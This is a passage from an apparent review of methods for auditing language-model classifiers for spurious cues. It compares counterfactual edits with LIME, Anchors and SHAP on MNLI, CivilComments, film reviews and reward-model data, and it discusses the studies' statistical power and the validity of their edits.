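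| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label in the data. Of the examples with the pattern in the last row, 83% are contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. About a third of the other examples are contradictions, or odds of 1 to 2, so the ratio is 10.

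A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but the last row is poor evidence for this. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points in that row, almost as much as for negation words, and the verdicts differ largely because the last row's test had 27 pairs and the negation test had 421. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that 27 pairs gave them a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, which matches a significance threshold of 0.05. At the threshold of 0.01 in step 6, the chance is about 14%, so BERT may well use the pattern. The fourth row is better evidence, because RoBERTa's average change over 78 pairs was close to zero even though the pattern was a strong predictor in the data.

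The HANS test set provides an independent check for word overlap. It contains sentence pairs in which the overlap cue often gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the two sentences share every word. On pairs of this kind, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. BERT clearly relies heavily on overlap and RoBERTa much less, a difference the yes-or-no verdicts don't show.

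### What else an edit changes

The edits may also exaggerate how much a model relies on a cue. Suppose the premise is "The children played in the park all afternoon" and the hypothesis is "The children played in the park". To remove the word overlap, the editor has to change the hypothesis to something like "Some kids had fun outdoors". The label is still entailment, but predicting it now requires linking "kids" to "children" and "outdoors" to "park". Even a model that uses no shortcut might become less confident. A useful control would be to paraphrase other examples just as heavily while leaving the overlap in place.

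Some edits also change the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that 45 kept the label. The other five had drifted slightly towards neutral, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If BERT's confidence in the original label correctly fell from near 100% to near zero on a tenth of the pairs, the average drop would be about ten points even if BERT used no shortcut. This is the extreme case, but the drops in the table are only 7 to 15 points, so even a few label changes matter.

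GPT-4o tries to remove all the suspected patterns in a text at once, so the measured drop is an upper bound on what each pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They also tested ten patterns on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. All ten passed for both models, with drops of 24 to 67 points. But interjections no longer passed for BERT when they removed one pattern at a time.

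A confirmed pattern isn't necessarily spurious. Six of the CivilComments patterns involve words for a religion, a race or a sexual orientation, and a classifier that labels comments toxic because of such words has a serious fault. But the largest drop came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good reasons to label a comment toxic.

Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 patterns on film reviews, and none passed. The patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing these words lowered BERT's probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because sentiment words are what the task is about. BERT may still use "terrible", because the edits had to keep the review negative in some other way, so BERT still had evidence for the same label.

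A spurious cue can escape detection for the same reason, if the rest of the text keeps the model confident. The edited MNLI examples all had the label that the pattern predicts, so they usually contained real evidence for that label. As with Anchors, an auditor should include texts in which the other evidence is weak or contradicts the cue.

One MNLI run of the method cost about $10 in language model fees, and the same edits can be reused on any number of classifiers. Outside auditors often lack the labelled training data that step 3 requires, but they can still edit texts to test a cue they suspect for other reasons.

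### Cues that are not words

One of the cues confirmed in both models was a hypothesis much longer than its premise. Neither LIME nor Anchors could identify this cue, because they can only return words. Suppose a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training, subtracts 0.01 points for every word, so a 400-word response loses 4 points. If "the" occurs 20 times, LIME gives it a coefficient of −0.2, and it gives most other words −0.01. These coefficients are correct and add up to −4, but a user who saw "the" at the top of the list would be unlikely to realize that the model penalizes length.

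Such a cue is easy to express in a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. In one subset, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4), as were responses with more than three bullet points (6.1). In another subset, responses with section headings were more likely to be preferred (2.8). They didn't test any reward model, so these patterns are only suspected cues. Some may even be legitimate, for example if the long responses in the first subset wander off the question.

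Testing a reward model for these cues requires edits to length and layout. The method in *DynaCF* (2026) shortens redundant text while keeping the main answer, or standardises headings, lists and spacing. It discards edits that share too few words with the original and, for some kinds of text, edits that change a number. If no edit remains, it records a sensitivity of zero. This rule is unsuitable for an audit because it counts an untestable response as one that passed.

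*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes edits that add a suspected feature and edits that remove it. Adding the feature is a useful second check because, if a model relies on it, both kinds of edit should change the model's output. GPT-5-mini writes the edits and is one of the two language models that grade them, so its grades may be biased towards its own edits.

Ravuru and Srivastava note that their method, which expresses cues as code, misses topics, styles and other cues that no simple rule can capture. In one subset of RewardBench2, none of the 95 candidates passed, and Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether the data contain no cue or only cues that their code can't express.

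In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure of how much word lists miss. They trained classifiers based on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small recent language model, and tried to reproduce the classifiers' decisions with short linear rules. Some rules used the presence of particular words in the text. Others used variables read from the model's internal activations and named after words in its vocabulary. Such a variable can be active when its word is absent. In one example, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both active for a text that contained neither word.

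On five tasks, rules using 32 words reproduced 74.6% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and rules using 16 internal variables reproduced 91.6%. Auditors are often most interested in a classifier's mistakes. On 281 mistakes from six tasks, the word rules matched the classifier 50.9% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would, and the rules using internal variables matched it 66.2% of the time.

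These rules use the same list of words for every text, whereas LIME can choose different words for each one, so the results aren't an upper bound on LIME's performance. A longer list can also do better, as the linear imitation of BERT did in Arora and colleagues' hotel-review study.

### Using an explainer to choose the edit

Researchers can also use an explainer to choose which word to edit, and the edit then tests whether the model relies on that word. Chen and Besenk (2026) studied this combination in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system's output stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output for every input.

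Chen and Besenk trained three small language models, one of them in two versions, to classify film reviews, news stories and GitHub issues. They compared three explainers, none of which was LIME or Anchors. The best was occlusion, which replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and records how much the output changes. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then rewrote the text to remove the highest-scoring word or replace it with a weaker one. An edit counted as a verified failure if it changed the prediction and passed automatic checks for meaning and fluency.

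When occlusion chose the word, 4.63% of the edits were verified failures, compared with 3.91% when the word was chosen at random. The difference is statistically significant but small, so explanations help a little in choosing edits, at least for these models. The abstract reports 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler methods, but most of that advantage comes from having a language model rewrite the text.

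The results for plain deletion are more worrying for LIME. When Chen and Besenk deleted the highest-scoring word from film-review sentences, DistilBERT's prediction changed 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the prediction and passed the checks. About nine in ten of the changed predictions therefore came from texts that had lost their meaning or no longer read naturally. LIME fits its coefficients to all the deletions without such checks.

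The checks were imperfect. Human judges found that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the meaning check had kept their label. But edits that change the label are the most likely to change the prediction, so they may make up a much larger share of the verified failures. One of Chen and Besenk's examples of a valid edit changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A sentiment classifier would arguably be right to change its prediction after that edit.

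The study did find convincing shortcuts. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency and clearly a spurious cue, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted category. On GitHub issues, removing the word "bug" often made the model misclassify the issue even when the text described an error. The word is real evidence of a bug report, but a model that relies on it too much will fail when developers don't use it.

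### Predicting a language model from a linear one

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) explained a linear model and checked the result by intervening inside a language model, whereas most tests of explainers on language models compare words. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the language model's internal activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and it was 76% accurate.

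SHAP can be computed exactly for a linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed then steered GPT-2 by raising each of 116 features, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations between scores from the probe and the effects of steering.

| Score from the linear probe | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
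|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The values of 0.26 and 0.41 are statistically significant, and the other two are not. SHAP's explanation of the linear probe is exact here, but its scores predict GPT-2's behaviour poorly because the probe and GPT-2 are different models, even though the probe takes GPT-2's activations as input.

The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. On a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score for one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background. The differences nearly cancel out in such an average, so its sign is largely due to chance. For single sentences, where this problem doesn't arise, the SHAP scores of active features still had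 a correlation of only 0.14 with the direction of the effect of switching the features off.

Agreement between explainers was no substitute for such a test. On a small neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but at most 0.28 with the size of the steering effects. An auditor shouldn't treat the same answer from two explainers as confirmation.

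Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction 77% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how well LIME would do, because they come from one small model from 2019 and the features are not words.

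### Faithfulness as agreement with interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build interventions into the definition of faithfulness. For them, an explanation is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a word with a mask placeholder, and it has to meet two conditions:

- *Agreement.* The scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
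- *Validity.* The model was trained on inputs altered in this way, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

LIME meets both the agreement and validity conditions on a linear classifier without normalisation, if it explains the total. On the model that outputs 1 only if two words are both present, it fails the agreement condition unless the tolerance is at least 0.5. LIME gives each word a coefficient of 0.5, which predicts a drop of 0.5 when one of them is removed, but the output actually drops by 1. On an ordinary language model, LIME's deletions usually fail the validity condition too.

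An auditor can measure agreement, so in this respect the new definition is more practical than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which refers to a reasoning process that nobody can observe. But the new definition makes faithfulness depend on the chosen intervention. An explanation might correctly predict what happens when a word is masked and be wrong about what happens when someone rewrites the sentence without it. UNMASK's fluent edits come closer to validity than random deletions do, since the model has at least trained on ordinary sentences.

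Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which developed the language model Steerling-8B to satisfy such conditions. Its training replaces random words with a mask placeholder, so a missing word is a normal input. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach may suit developers of new models, but it doesn't help an auditor examine an existing one.

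### Running LIME and Anchors on larger models

Anchors is very slow on larger models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) ran it on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model with 8 billion parameters, to explain the sentiment of short film reviews. One explanation took 513 seconds on average on a server with four graphics processors. An auditor would need explanations of 230 texts to have an even chance of seeing a cue that occurs in 0.3% of texts, which would take about 33 hours at that speed.

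MAnchors saves time by storing a partly finished rule, with a precision of about 0.8, for each text it explains from scratch. For a similar text, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text, such as "best" with "nice". It then continues the normal search until the precision reaches 0.95. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the average time to 59 seconds and the number of perturbed texts by 87%. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, the time fell from 270 to 59 seconds for film reviews and from 259 to 89 seconds for news.

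The rules became slightly worse, with an average length of 5.4 words instead of 4.3 on Llama and a coverage of 0.09 instead of 0.10. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the rules still contain spurious cues. A text often has several valid anchors, and MAnchors starts from words that resemble those in earlier anchors, so it could more often leave out a cue that occurs in only a few texts.

Even with this improvement, an edit test needs far less computation than Anchors once the auditor suspects a particular cue. Testing the negation cue on 421 MNLI pairs takes 842 runs of the classifier, while Yu and colleagues write that finding a single anchor takes thousands.

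Researchers who apply LIME to generative language models usually change it first. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a version that works on whole sentences, because removing single words damages the syntax and adds noise. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) makes small edits to the prompt and uses word meanings to measure how close each edited prompt is to the original. Both changes should make the inputs more natural, but a sentence-level explanation can't identify a single word such as "Posting".

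Other explainers are also slow. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) covers language models that classify texts from a prompt alone, including systems that screen job applications and predict the outcome of court appeals. It describes explanations as "prohibitively slow to compute" even when the model is open. It compares explanations with the passages that human annotators marked as important, which again tests plausibility.

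*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids most of the cost of querying a closed model by using a smaller open one in its place. The method takes an answer from the closed model, then measures how the smaller model's probability of that answer changes when parts of the input are masked. The scores describe the smaller model, so they won't reveal a spurious cue that the closed model relies on and the smaller one ignores. BERT and RoBERTa relied on different cues even though they were trained on the same MNLI examples, so an auditor can't assume that two language models rely on the same ones.
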